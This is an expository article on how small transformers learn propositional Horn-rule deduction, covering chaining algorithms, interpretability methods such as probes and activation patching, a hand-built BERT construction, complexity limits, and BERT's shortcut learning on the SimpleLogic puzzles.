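# How small transformers solve propositional logic and rule-chaining problems

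## Rules, facts and transformers: the background

Propositional deduction works out what follows from whole statements, each either true or false. In its simplest useful form, it starts with facts, which are statements given as true, and if-then rules. A short computer program can derive everything that follows from them. Since about 2020, researchers have also given these puzzles to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which learn from solved examples instead of being given such a program. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) credits Clark and colleagues (2020) and Tafjord and colleagues (2021) with first showing that transformers can learn to solve them, even when a puzzle needs more steps than any in training.

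A network can reach the right answer by applying the rules or by using a shortcut, a pattern that tends to go with the answer. For example, any given statement is more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules, so the network might rely on the number of rules. To find out which method a network uses, researchers train small transformers on these puzzles and then examine the computation inside.

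### The puzzles

A proposition is a statement that is true or false. Here each one is represented by a single letter with no other meaning. A fact is a proposition that the puzzle gives as true. A Horn rule, also called a definite clause, is an if-then rule with a single conclusion and one or more premises joined by "and". For example, b∧d→c means "if b and d, then c". The query is the proposition that the model has to decide.

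One puzzle will serve as the example throughout this section:

- Facts: a, d
- Rules: a→b, b∧d→c, c→e, f→e

Facts and rules *entail* a proposition if it is true under every assignment of true and false that satisfies them all. This puzzle entails e, because a forces b, b and d together force c, and c forces e. It does not entail f, because every rule still holds when f is false and the other five letters are true. The rules also hold if f is true instead, so f could be either. The usual label for the query f is nonetheless "false", which in this literature means "not provable" rather than "provably untrue".

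*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines provability recursively. A proposition is provable if it is a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable. For Horn rules, a proposition is provable exactly when the facts and rules entail it.

There are two standard ways to check. Forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are already known, adds the conclusions to what is known, and repeats until nothing new follows. On the example it goes like this:

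1. The known propositions are a and d. Only a→b applies, and it yields b.
2. Now b and d are both known, so b∧d→c yields c.
3. From c, the rule c→e yields e.

A further pass adds nothing, since f→e never gets its premise.

Backward chaining starts from the query e instead. Two rules, c→e and f→e, conclude e. If the procedure tries c→e first, it must prove c. Only b∧d→c concludes c, so both b and d need proof. Since d is a fact and b follows from the fact a by a→b, the derivation is complete. If the procedure had tried f→e first, it would have had to back up and try the other rule, because f is not a fact and no rule concludes it. Both procedures are sound, meaning that whatever they derive follows from the rules and facts. *Tensor Logic* (2025) notes this for Datalog, a simple logic programming language.

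A well-written program can solve Horn-rule puzzles in time proportional to their length. Full propositional logic, which allows "or" and "not" anywhere, is NP-complete, and Zhang and colleagues give that as their reason for using only definite clauses.

### Why "depth" is slippery

Proof depth is the number of successive rounds of rule application needed to reach the query. In the example, a and d have depth 0, b has depth 1, c has depth 2 and e has depth 3. The shortest derivation of a provable query has the same length whether counted forward from the facts or backward from the query.

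An unprovable query has no derivation, so we can only measure the work needed to establish that none exists, which depends on the procedure. For the query f, backward chaining fails immediately because no rule concludes f, which suggests a depth of 0. Forward chaining needs three rounds, through b, c and e, to exhaust what follows without deriving f, which suggests a depth of 3.

Studies define the depth of a false query in two ways. Zhang and colleagues count backward. They consider all possible proof trees, take the depth of the shallowest failing branch in each, and use the greatest of those depths. Vompa and Tammet count rounds of forward inference until no new propositions can be derived. The choice affects training because researchers usually balance their datasets so that each depth contains as many provable as unprovable queries. Vompa and Tammet found that balancing random puzzles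 by backward depth leaves the unprovable ones concentrated at shallow forward depths. A model could then score well by detecting how many propositions follow from the facts, without checking whether the query is one of them. Because the definitions differ, accuracies "at depth 6" from two different studies are also only loosely comparable for false queries.

### What a transformer does with a puzzle

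The puzzle enters the network as a sequence of tokens, roughly one per symbol, such as "a", "→" or "b". (Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs in stilted English, with 150 adjectives as propositions.) The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, with 256 entries in Vompa and Tammet's basic eight-layer model. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because what one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it, and the stream does no processing itself.

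A layer usually has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. A head works by computing three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector has nothing to do with the logical query. The clash of names is unfortunate and too well established to change.) For position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every visible position $j$. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to position $i$

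$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. So queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what arrives. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the answer position into a score, or logit, for each possible answer token.

The attention mask determines which positions each position can receive information from. With causal attention, standard in chatbots, these are only itself and earlier positions, so the order of the rules matters. Suppose the prompt lists c→e first and a→b last. The vectors at c→e can never reflect that c holds, because the rules needed to derive c all come later in the text, so the inference has to happen at later positions. With bidirectional attention, as in the 2018 language model BERT, every position can receive information from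 every other. Vompa and Tammet's "bidirectional prefix mask" uses bidirectional attention within the puzzle and causal attention for the answer, which is generated left to right.

A transformer processes positions in parallel but runs its layers one after another, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. Vompa and Tammet argue that if each layer can do one round of lookups, forward chaining needs at least as many layers as rounds, which means at least three for the query e. In principle, a network could use fewer layers by merging rules before any fact reaches them, for example by turning a→b and b→c into a→c. The number of layers needed for a chain of single-premise rules would then grow only with the logarithm of its length. When rules have several premises, though, the number of merged rules can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues showed that the architecture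 allows plain forward chaining by setting a BERT's weights by hand so that it runs the method layer by layer, but the BERT models they trained on examples learned statistical shortcuts instead.

All of this concerns direct answers, where the model immediately outputs "true" or "false" and any reasoning has to happen inside the layers. With a chain of thought, the model instead writes out a→b, b∧d→c, c→e before giving the verdict. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the conclusion c is already in the text when the model has to produce c→e, and no single pass through the layers has to cover more than one step. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2026) calls reasoning in written steps "horizontal" and reasoning across the layers "vertical".

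### Completing a rule with an induction head

A chain of thought requires the model to look up rules in the prompt. One well-studied mechanism that can do this is the induction head, which completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B] by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at B also records that A came just before. In the later layer, the query vector at the second A matches a key vector computed from that record, so the head attends to B and copies it to the output.

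Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* why one layer is not enough. The vectors at B and at the second A initially have no information in common, so a query and a key have nothing to match on. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks, and could read the whole mechanism off its weight matrices.

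Now suppose the prompt contains the rule a→b and the model has to continue "a→". The arrow sits in the way, so the copying has to span slightly different distances:

1. In the first layer, one head copies the token two places back. At the position of b, that token is a.
2. Another first-layer head copies the token one place back. At the final arrow, that token is also a.
3. In the second layer, the final arrow's query vector, computed from its copy of a, matches the key vector at b, computed from b's copy of a. The head copies b, and the model outputs b.

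Induction heads do not rely on which letters usually follow which. Elhage and colleagues tested them on random tokens repeated in the same order, and the heads still picked out the right continuation. This property suits them to puzzles whose letters have no meaning.

However, applying a rule requires checking that its premises hold as well as looking it up. The same three heads would complete "f→" with e, although nothing in the puzzle establishes f. Similarly, b∧d→c applies only if both b and d hold. Some other part of the computation must therefore keep track of what has been derived. The written text can hold much of this record when the model uses a chain of thought, but when it answers directly, the record can only be in the residual stream.

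### Probes, attention patterns and patching

One can check whether a trained model keeps such a record by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Here, the probe would be trained on vectors from thousands of puzzles, taken at the token c after the second layer, to predict whether c is derivable. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so if it is accurate on new puzzles, the vectors contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its known weaknesses.

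A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. The probe may have computed the answer from other information in the vector, or from some regularity in the puzzles, rather than reading it directly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) cites a check by Hewitt and Liang (2019) for whether a probe is learning the task itself. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and measure how well it does.

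A probe can read information from a model that has little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that reads true or false from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its evidence into separate features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Huang and Chang's *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in a 12-layer image model trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes read the count from the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the vectors there had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on those positions, but replacing the vectors changed the model's answer,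 so a probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent.

Inspecting attention patterns is more direct. Plotting the weights $A_{ij}$ shows, for instance, that the final arrow puts nearly all its weight on b. The plot shows where a head takes information from on that input, but not what the head copies or whether the copy affects the answer. When nothing matches, heads often attend to a default token whose value vector tends to be small, so a striking pattern may move almost no information. Elhage and colleagues also warn against generalising from the patterns on a single text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument over whether attention can explain a model back to 2019, soon after BERT appeared.

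Activation patching intervenes in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the example would run as follows. Take the original puzzle with the query e, where the answer is "true". Make a corrupted copy in which the fact d gives way to an irrelevant fact g, so that c and e no longer follow and the answer is "false". Run the model on the original and save its internal vectors. Then run it on the corrupted puzzle, but overwrite one vector, say the one at c after the second layer, with the saved one. If the answer switches to "true", that vector was *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, from corrupted to original, tests whether the vector was *necessary*. (The corruption needs some care. Replacing d with f would be useless, because f→e would then prove e by the other route.)

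The two directions, restoring and damaging, can give different results. The Horn rule b∧d→c is an AND. If the corrupted puzzle lacks both b and d, restoring the model's record of b alone does not restore the answer, so a test of sufficiency alone would miss b's role. Damaging either record in the original run does break the answer. The two rules for e form an OR. If f is added to the facts, e has two independent proofs, so damaging the record of c leaves the answer intact, and a test of necessity alone would wrongly suggest that c plays no role. Training can also produce ORs inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when another head is disabled, in one study making up for about 70% of the lost effect.

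Patching one component at a time also generally cannot show whether a head's effect on the answer would stay the same if an earlier head had changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. In the idealised case where one component's output depends linearly on the other's, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of a standard family of possible interactions untested with two components, and 71.4% with five. The remedy is to patch components jointly. These interactions can be small, however. When Kadu and colleagues ran the missing test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the later head's effect typically changed by under 3%.

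Even careful patching supports conclusions only about the kind of prompts used. This is a serious limitation for logic puzzles, because a model may follow the rules on puzzles from one generator and fail on puzzles from another.

### Why the models are small

Toy models make these methods much easier to use well. Researchers know the correct algorithm in advance, so they can look for its specific traces, such as whether b is available after the first layer and c after the second. They can also use a solver to find the true status of every proposition in every puzzle. The data are practically unlimited. Maltoni and Ferrara use only five single-premise rules over 20 letters, which allow about 469 billion different puzzles, far too many to memorise. Researchers can also inspect the entire network when it has only two or three layers and a handful of heads, whereas in a large model they must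 choose which parts to examine.

According to Maltoni and Ferrara, pretrained language models in comparable studies often answer only 70–80% of the test puzzles correctly, the puzzles involve just a few rules, and the analyses describe broad stages of processing but often cannot rule out that the model uses a sophisticated shortcut. Small models trained from scratch typically reach near-perfect accuracy and can be analyzed in much finer detail. Finding a mechanism in a two-layer network shows that transformers can learn it, but separate evidence is needed to show that a large language model uses it too.

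## A transformer built by hand to apply rules step by step

A network might fail at deduction because its architecture cannot perform it, or because training did not find the right weights. Zhang and colleagues ruled out the first explanation for BERT by setting its weights by hand. Their network runs one round of forward chaining per layer and answers every puzzle correctly if it has enough layers.

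Let $K_0$ be the set of facts and $K_t$ the set of propositions known after $t$ rounds. One round of forward chaining is then

$$K_{t+1} = K_t \cup \{\, c : \text{some rule } p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge p_m \to c \text{ has all its premises in } K_t \,\}.$$

Each round adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises were all in the known set before the round. In the example from the background, with the facts a and d and the rules a→b, b∧d→c, c→e and f→e, the set grows from $K_0$ = {a, d} to $K_3$ = {a, b, c, d, e} and then stops. All the rules that can fire in a round fire together, regardless of their position in the text. This suits a transformer layer because it updates all positions at once. Every rule must also be able to receive information from every other, which BERT's bidirectional attention allows.

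### How the first layer stores the puzzle

BERT-base, the standard 12-layer version, represents each token as a vector of 768 entries. The construction stores the puzzle in 256 of them, split into four blocks of 64. Three blocks hold the premises of a rule and the fourth holds its conclusion. In each block, 63 entries form a signature that identifies the proposition, and the last is a truth bit, which is 1 if the proposition is known and 0 otherwise. The signatures are random unit vectors. Zhang and colleagues redrew them until every pair had a dot product below 0.5, which took at most 200 tries.

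The first layer turns the text into vectors of this form. The paper's appendix leaves the individual weights of this layer to the code, but it specifies what the layer has to produce:

- Each rule goes into the token that ends its sentence. A rule with fewer than three premises gets dummy premises that always count as true, so a→b becomes a∧true∧true→b.
- Each fact also goes into the token that ends its sentence, in the form of a rule such as true→a.
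- The query e becomes the rule e→e and goes into the marker token that opens every BERT input.
- Each premise token inside a rule receives a rule that can never fire. The token a in a→b, for instance, receives false→a.

The rules e→e and false→a look pointless, but the later layers need both.

### One round in one layer

All the later layers share the same weights. In each of them, three attention heads, one per premise block, check whether the premises of every rule are known. Take a premise with signature $u$, and a position whose stored conclusion has signature $v$ and truth bit $r$. The head gives that position the score

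$$\beta\left(u \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{4}\, r\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a large constant. If the conclusion is a different proposition from the premise, the score stays below $\tfrac34\beta$. If it is the same proposition but not yet known, the score is $\beta$, and if it is the same and known, $\tfrac54\beta$. With $\beta$ above 300 ln 10, or about 690, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the positions with the highest score, and the head copies their truth bit. It therefore returns a number between 0.8 and 1 if some rule or fact has established the premise, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.

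The bonus of $\tfrac14\beta$ for known conclusions makes the head compute an OR. For example, c→e and f→e both conclude e, and the head reads a 1 even if only one of them has fired.

The rules that never fire cover premises that nothing in the puzzle concludes, such as f. Without false→f, the head would find no match for f and attend to whichever unrelated proposition scored highest, possibly a known one. The rule f→e could then fire by accident. With false→f, the head has an exact match, whose truth bit is 0.

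The feed-forward block then computes the AND. It adds the three readings to get a sum $s$ and sets the truth bit of the rule's conclusion to

$$r' = 10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2.4)\big],$$

where ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Three known premises give a sum of at least 2.4, which makes $r'$ exactly 1. If even one premise is missing, the sum is at most 2.2 and $r'$ is 0. The block also resets the truth bits of the premises, so the next layer checks them afresh. Earlier conclusions survive this because the rules behind them fire again: b stays known as long as a does.

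On the example, with e as the query, five layers are enough:

| Layer | What happens | Known propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores the rules, facts and query as vectors | a, d |
| 2 | a→b fires | a, b, d |
| 3 | b∧d→c fires | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | c→e fires | a, b, c, d, e |
| 5 | e→e fires at the opening marker | answer: "true" |

In layer 2, the heads for the rule b∧d→c read roughly 0 for b, 1 for d and 1 for the dummy premise. The sum of about 2 is below the threshold, so the rule does not fire yet. In layer 3, the heads read roughly 1 for b, and the rule fires. The sum for f→e never exceeds about 2, because the only stored conclusion that matches f comes from false→f.

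The last layer uses the same weights as the earlier ones. The query is stored at the opening marker as the rule e→e, so an ordinary round of forward chaining checks whether e is known and sets the marker's truth bit accordingly. The network reads its answer from that bit. The rule e→e cannot prove e by itself, because its truth bit starts at 0 and the rule can only copy that 0 until another rule establishes e. If the query were f, the marker would hold f→f, its bit would stay at 0 through every layer, and the answer would be "false".

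### The theorem and the check

One layer stores the puzzle and one reads the answer, which leaves the others for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved that, for a BERT with $n$ layers, there are weights that solve every puzzle in their class that needs at most $n-2$ steps. They programmed these weights into the exact architecture of BERT-base, whose 12 layers allow ten steps. The network solved the puzzles up to depth 10 with 100% accuracy, using a small proportion of its parameters. Their puzzle class only goes up to depth 6, so the network has more layers than these puzzles require.

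With too few layers, this network answers "false" to provable queries that need too many rounds. A four-layer version would make this mistake on the example because it derives e in its last layer, too late for the marker to read it. The network still answers every unprovable query correctly, however one defines the depth of such queries, because it marks a proposition as known only if the proposition follows.

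Regardless of depth, the design also handles at most three premises per rule. It has three premise blocks because the puzzles allow no more than that, and longer rules would need more blocks and more heads.

### Following a chain in fewer layers

A transformer does not always need a layer for every step. Suppose a puzzle has the fact $p_0$, the eight rules $p_0 \to p_1$, $p_1 \to p_2$, …, $p_7 \to p_8$, and the query $p_8$. The hand-built BERT would need ten layers for it. A network can manage with fewer if it joins rules in pairs before applying any fact:

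1. Join neighbouring rules. From $p_0 \to p_1$ and $p_1 \to p_2$ comes $p_0 \to p_2$, and in the same way $p_1 \to p_3$, and so on up to $p_6 \to p_8$.
2. Join the two-link rules. From $p_0 \to p_2$ and $p_2 \to p_4$ comes $p_0 \to p_4$, and so on up to $p_4 \to p_8$.
3. Join the four-link rules $p_0 \to p_4$ and $p_4 \to p_8$ to get $p_0 \to p_8$.

Applying the rule $p_0 \to p_8$ to the fact $p_0$ proves the query $p_8$. Each round of joining rules doubles the number of links a rule can span, so a chain of $k$ links takes about $\log_2 k$ rounds. Eight links take three rounds, and 1,024 links take ten.

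Attention can do this with very little memory, because each position only has to store one pointer. The position for $p_4$ starts with a pointer to $p_3$. It attends to $p_3$ and copies its pointer, which points to $p_2$. In the next round it copies $p_2$'s pointer, which by then points to $p_0$.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can work this way on a task built from repeated induction-head lookups. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a has b after it, so one lookup gives b. The last b before that one has c after it, so two lookups give c. A transformer can follow $k$ such lookups with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, or five layers for eight lookups, whereas doing them one at a time would take $k$ steps. It needs only one head per layer and vectors whose size does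 not grow with $k$. The paper also shows that transformers of limited width cannot do fundamentally better, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need a logarithmic number of communication rounds to tell one large ring of nodes from two rings of half the size.

Each lookup in this task leads to exactly one place, whereas rules can branch, as a→b and a→c do. One pointer per position is then not enough. The general problem is reachability, or whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another, with propositions as nodes and single-premise rules as arrows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, solve it with a table covering every pair of nodes. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ arrows leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

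$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

This method applies pair-joining to all pairs at once. The transformer needs $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ nodes, plus $n^3$ blank tokens as workspace. For a puzzle with 30 propositions, it needs 28 layers and 27,000 blank tokens. Plain forward chaining on 30 propositions never takes more than 29 rounds, because every round before the last must add something, so 31 layers built like the hand-built BERT would also be enough. The logarithmic depth saves many layers only on larger puzzles.

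### Why conjunctions get in the way

Joining a→b with b∧d→c gives a∧d→c, which keeps the premise d. If d is a fact, as in the example, the network can remove it, leaving a→c, a link in an ordinary chain. But if d needs a long derivation, the joined rule has to include d's premises, then their premises, and so on. Suppose every rule has two premises and no premise appears twice. A joined rule then has four premises if it covers two steps, 16 if it covers four, and 256 if it covers eight. With three premises per rule, the eight-step version has 6,561.

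With only 30 propositions in a puzzle, many of the 256 premises must repeat, but there can still be a huge number of different joined rules. Single-premise rules allow at most 30 × 30 = 900 combinations of premise and conclusion, which fit in a table. Once rules can have any number of premises, each conclusion can go with any subset of the 30 propositions, and there are more than a billion subsets. Alternative proofs further increase the number of ways to join rules. If two rules conclude each proposition and each rule has two premises, there are eight ways to assemble a two-step rule for a given conclusion and 32,768 ways to assemble a four-step one. Forward chaining avoids this growth because it only needs to track 30 truth bits.

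Some puzzles with conjunctions are easier than this. Suppose $p_1 \wedge q_1$ implies both $p_2$ and $q_2$, which together imply both $p_3$ and $q_3$, and so on. Joining two stages gives $p_1 \wedge q_1 \to p_3$, which still has only two premises, and joining more stages doesn't add any. Vompa and Tammet relate the amount of computation needed for joining to the largest number of propositions that any joined rule must contain. Joining the rules in a good order can keep that number down, but finding the best order is NP-hard.

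### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer method could handle conjunctions in a few layers. Deduction with Horn rules is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and "complete" means that any problem in P can be translated into a Horn puzzle with little computation. A method that solved all Horn puzzles in a small, fixed number of parallel steps would therefore do the same for every problem in P, including those that seem to require many steps in sequence.

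A transformer with a fixed number of layers is a method of that kind. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared such transformers with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, and each gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches some threshold. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, provided that the numbers inside it have a precision of $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, which is a standard assumption, no such transformer can solve all Horn puzzles. (The formal result concerns satisfiability. A query follows from the facts and rules exactly when adding "not the query" makes them unsatisfiable, so the two problems are equally hard.)

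*Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) relaxes the condition on precision, extending the result to levels far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

More importantly, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. It implies that, for any given number of layers, errors must appear at some puzzle size, but it does not specify that size. It is therefore consistent with the hand-built BERT, which needs more layers as proofs get longer, and with 31 layers being enough for every puzzle with 30 propositions.

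The theorem also concerns only exact solutions, so a model that gets a single unusual puzzle wrong would be consistent with it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a shallow circuit can fail to solve a problem exactly and still be correct on all but a vanishing fraction of the inputs. A model could therefore be nearly perfect on randomly generated puzzles without contradicting the theorem, and the theorem alone cannot explain poor accuracy on them.

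Making the network wider does not remove the limit unless the width grows faster than any polynomial, according to Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper. Letting the number of layers grow logarithmically helps with reachability, and hence with single-premise rules. A fixed number of layers cannot handle these at unlimited size either, again under standard assumptions. Logarithmic growth would be enough for Horn rules in general only if NC = P, where NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input length. Few complexity theorists expect them to be equal, so the trouble with joining conjunctions is probably not just a weakness of that one method.

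### How writing the steps out lifts the limit

These limits apply to direct answers. The 2022 theorem explicitly excludes models that condition on their own earlier output, as a model does when it writes a chain of thought. He and colleagues describe a model that writes $T$ tokens as making $T$ sequential passes through its layers, so the length of the computation grows with the length of the text.

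For a Horn puzzle, the written text can hold the known set. Each new step then requires the model to find one rule whose premises are all in the text and whose conclusion is not, which is a small job for a single pass. A puzzle with $N$ propositions and at least one fact needs at most $N-1$ such steps. (Hand-set weights can even decide 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, by writing out a search.)

Merrill and Sabharwal note in their 2025 paper that a transformer is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes grows only logarithmically with the input. Writing also doesn't automatically bring the savings of pair-joining. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model following $k$ lookups has to write at least $k$ tokens, unless it is very wide. Eight lookups would thus take at least eight written tokens, whereas a five-layer model can follow them without writing any.

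He and colleagues saw the effect of written steps in small transformers trained to multiply a sequence of elements of a finite group, such as permutations of five objects, rather than to solve logic puzzles. Four-layer models that wrote down the running product solved every length they tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps did well only on short sequences, though adding layers raised the length at which their accuracy collapsed.

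### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from other weights and adjusts them to reduce errors on examples, so it may arrive at different ones.

On some tasks, trained models come close to the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on their lookup task, using strings of 100 letters and up to 16 lookups. Four layers handled up to four lookups, five layers up to eight and six layers all 16, as the formula $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups of the mathematical construction. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 experiments on multiplying permutations, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, while their most efficient construction needs four.

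Training has worked much less well on Horn puzzles. The BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained on examples relied on statistical shortcuts, even though it has the same architecture as the hand-built one. Vompa and Tammet reduced the shortcuts, but on proofs of depth 6 or less, models that answered directly still needed up to 128 layers to match models that wrote out their steps. The hand-built model needs only eight layers for proofs of that depth.

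The training signal may account for part of this difference. In the lookup and permutation experiments, the model had to produce a correct result at every position, so it also received feedback on short versions of the problem. A Horn puzzle with a direct answer provides only one label, "true" or "false", and counting the rules already predicts that label better than chance. This explanation is a conjecture, and Sanford and colleagues leave open how training finds the logarithmic solutions even on their own task.

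## BERT on SimpleLogic: high accuracy from statistical shortcuts

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a close successor of BERT, on computer-generated puzzles in simple English. One puzzle includes the statements that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green, and the model has to judge whether Bob is green. Some of the puzzles also use negation and relations such as "chases", which go beyond Horn rules over propositions. A model trained on proofs of up to three steps answered 99.3% of new puzzles of the same kind correctly, and 97.6% of puzzles whose proofs took five steps. The models seemed to have learned deduction, and Clark and colleagues described them as limited "soft theorem provers".

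They left open whether the network was reasoning, and claimed only that its answers reliably matched those of a formal reasoner. In some of their own tests, the answers matched less often. In one, they took queries that the model had correctly called true and deleted a sentence that every proof needed. The answer should always have changed to "false", but it did so only 81% of the time. When they deleted a sentence that the proof did not need, the answer stayed correct in over 99% of cases. A model that judges a puzzle partly by its overall appearance would make errors like these, because deleting one sentence out of about 19 barely changes how the puzzle looks.

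Another test used hand-written rules about electric circuits. On the largest set, a model trained on proofs of up to five steps scored 76.7%, while one trained on proofs of at most one step scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors made by the models trained on deeper proofs were on a type of query that the puzzle generator had rarely produced. Clark and colleagues warned that generated training data could leave a model with such a "blind spot".

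Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, added that randomly drawn puzzles are not necessarily hard. They constructed much harder puzzles, and transformers performed surprisingly well on them but needed carefully sampled training data to generalise to larger puzzles.

High accuracy on new puzzles from the training generator is therefore weak evidence that a model applies the rules. Zhang and colleagues gave BERT a stronger test by keeping the task the same and changing only how the puzzles were sampled.

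### SimpleLogic and its two generators

They called their class of puzzles SimpleLogic. It contains only facts, Horn rules and a query, within these limits:

- 5 to 30 propositions, chosen from 150 adjectives
- at least one fact, and at most as many facts as propositions
- up to four times as many rules as propositions, each with one to three premises
- a proof depth of 0 to 6, with the depth of unprovable queries counted backward

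In one example, the task is to decide whether Alice is disgusted, given 36 rules and the single fact that she is frail. The rules lead from "frail" to "helpless", "broad-minded", "impatient" and "long". Three rules conclude "disgusted", but they require "fancy", "blushing" or "frantic". Those three attributes and "gifted" can be derived only from one another or from "disgusted", so none of the five can be established and the correct answer is "false".

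Drawing puzzles uniformly from this class would produce a poor dataset. There are so many more ways to choose 120 rules than to choose 20 that over 99.99% of the puzzles would have 30 propositions and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that produce puzzles of all sizes.

Rule-Priority first samples the numbers of propositions, facts and rules, each uniformly from its range. It then generates the facts and rules at random, selects a random query and computes the query's label by forward chaining.

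Label-Priority decides what is true before it writes any rules:

1. It arranges the propositions in levels and randomly labels each one true or false.
2. For each proposition above the first level, it adds a rule whose premises come from the previous level and have the same label as the conclusion.
3. It adds further random rules, but rejects any that would lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
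4. It makes the true propositions of the first level the facts, and picks a random query.

Suppose the first level contains a (true) and f (false), and the second contains b (true) and g (false). Step 2 adds a→b and f→g. Step 3 could add g→a, but never b→g. The only fact is a. This method needs no solver because the labels chosen at the start match what is provable. Every true proposition is either a fact or follows from true propositions in the previous level, and no rule derives a false proposition from true ones.

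Either generator can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic. They differ only in how often they produce each kind, so a model that applies the rules correctly would do equally well on both.

### Accuracy by depth

Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 puzzles per depth with each generator, or 560,000 per generator. (The version of the paper published in 2023 gives 40,000 and 280,000.) They trained one BERT on each dataset and a third on a mixture of the two. The training data contained only the puzzles and their labels, and the models answered directly. The table gives their percentage accuracy on new puzzles of each depth.

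| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
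| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* (variant of Label-Priority) | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each model is nearly perfect on puzzles like those it was trained on, and much worse on others. At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles falls from 95.5% to 57.3% when it is tested on Label-Priority puzzles, compared with 50% for random guessing.

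The two single-generator models fail in different ways when tested on the other generator's puzzles. The Rule-Priority model scores 99.3% at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, then falls steeply. On their own, these results would also fit a model that applies rules correctly but only for a few steps. The Label-Priority model scores just 66.9% at depth 1, where settling the query takes a single step, and 53.0% at depth 2. Its accuracy then rises with depth, reaching 69.2% at depth 6. A limit on the number of steps cannot explain this, because it would make the shallow puzzles the easiest. This model therefore did not learn a general way of applying even one rule from the Label-Priority data.

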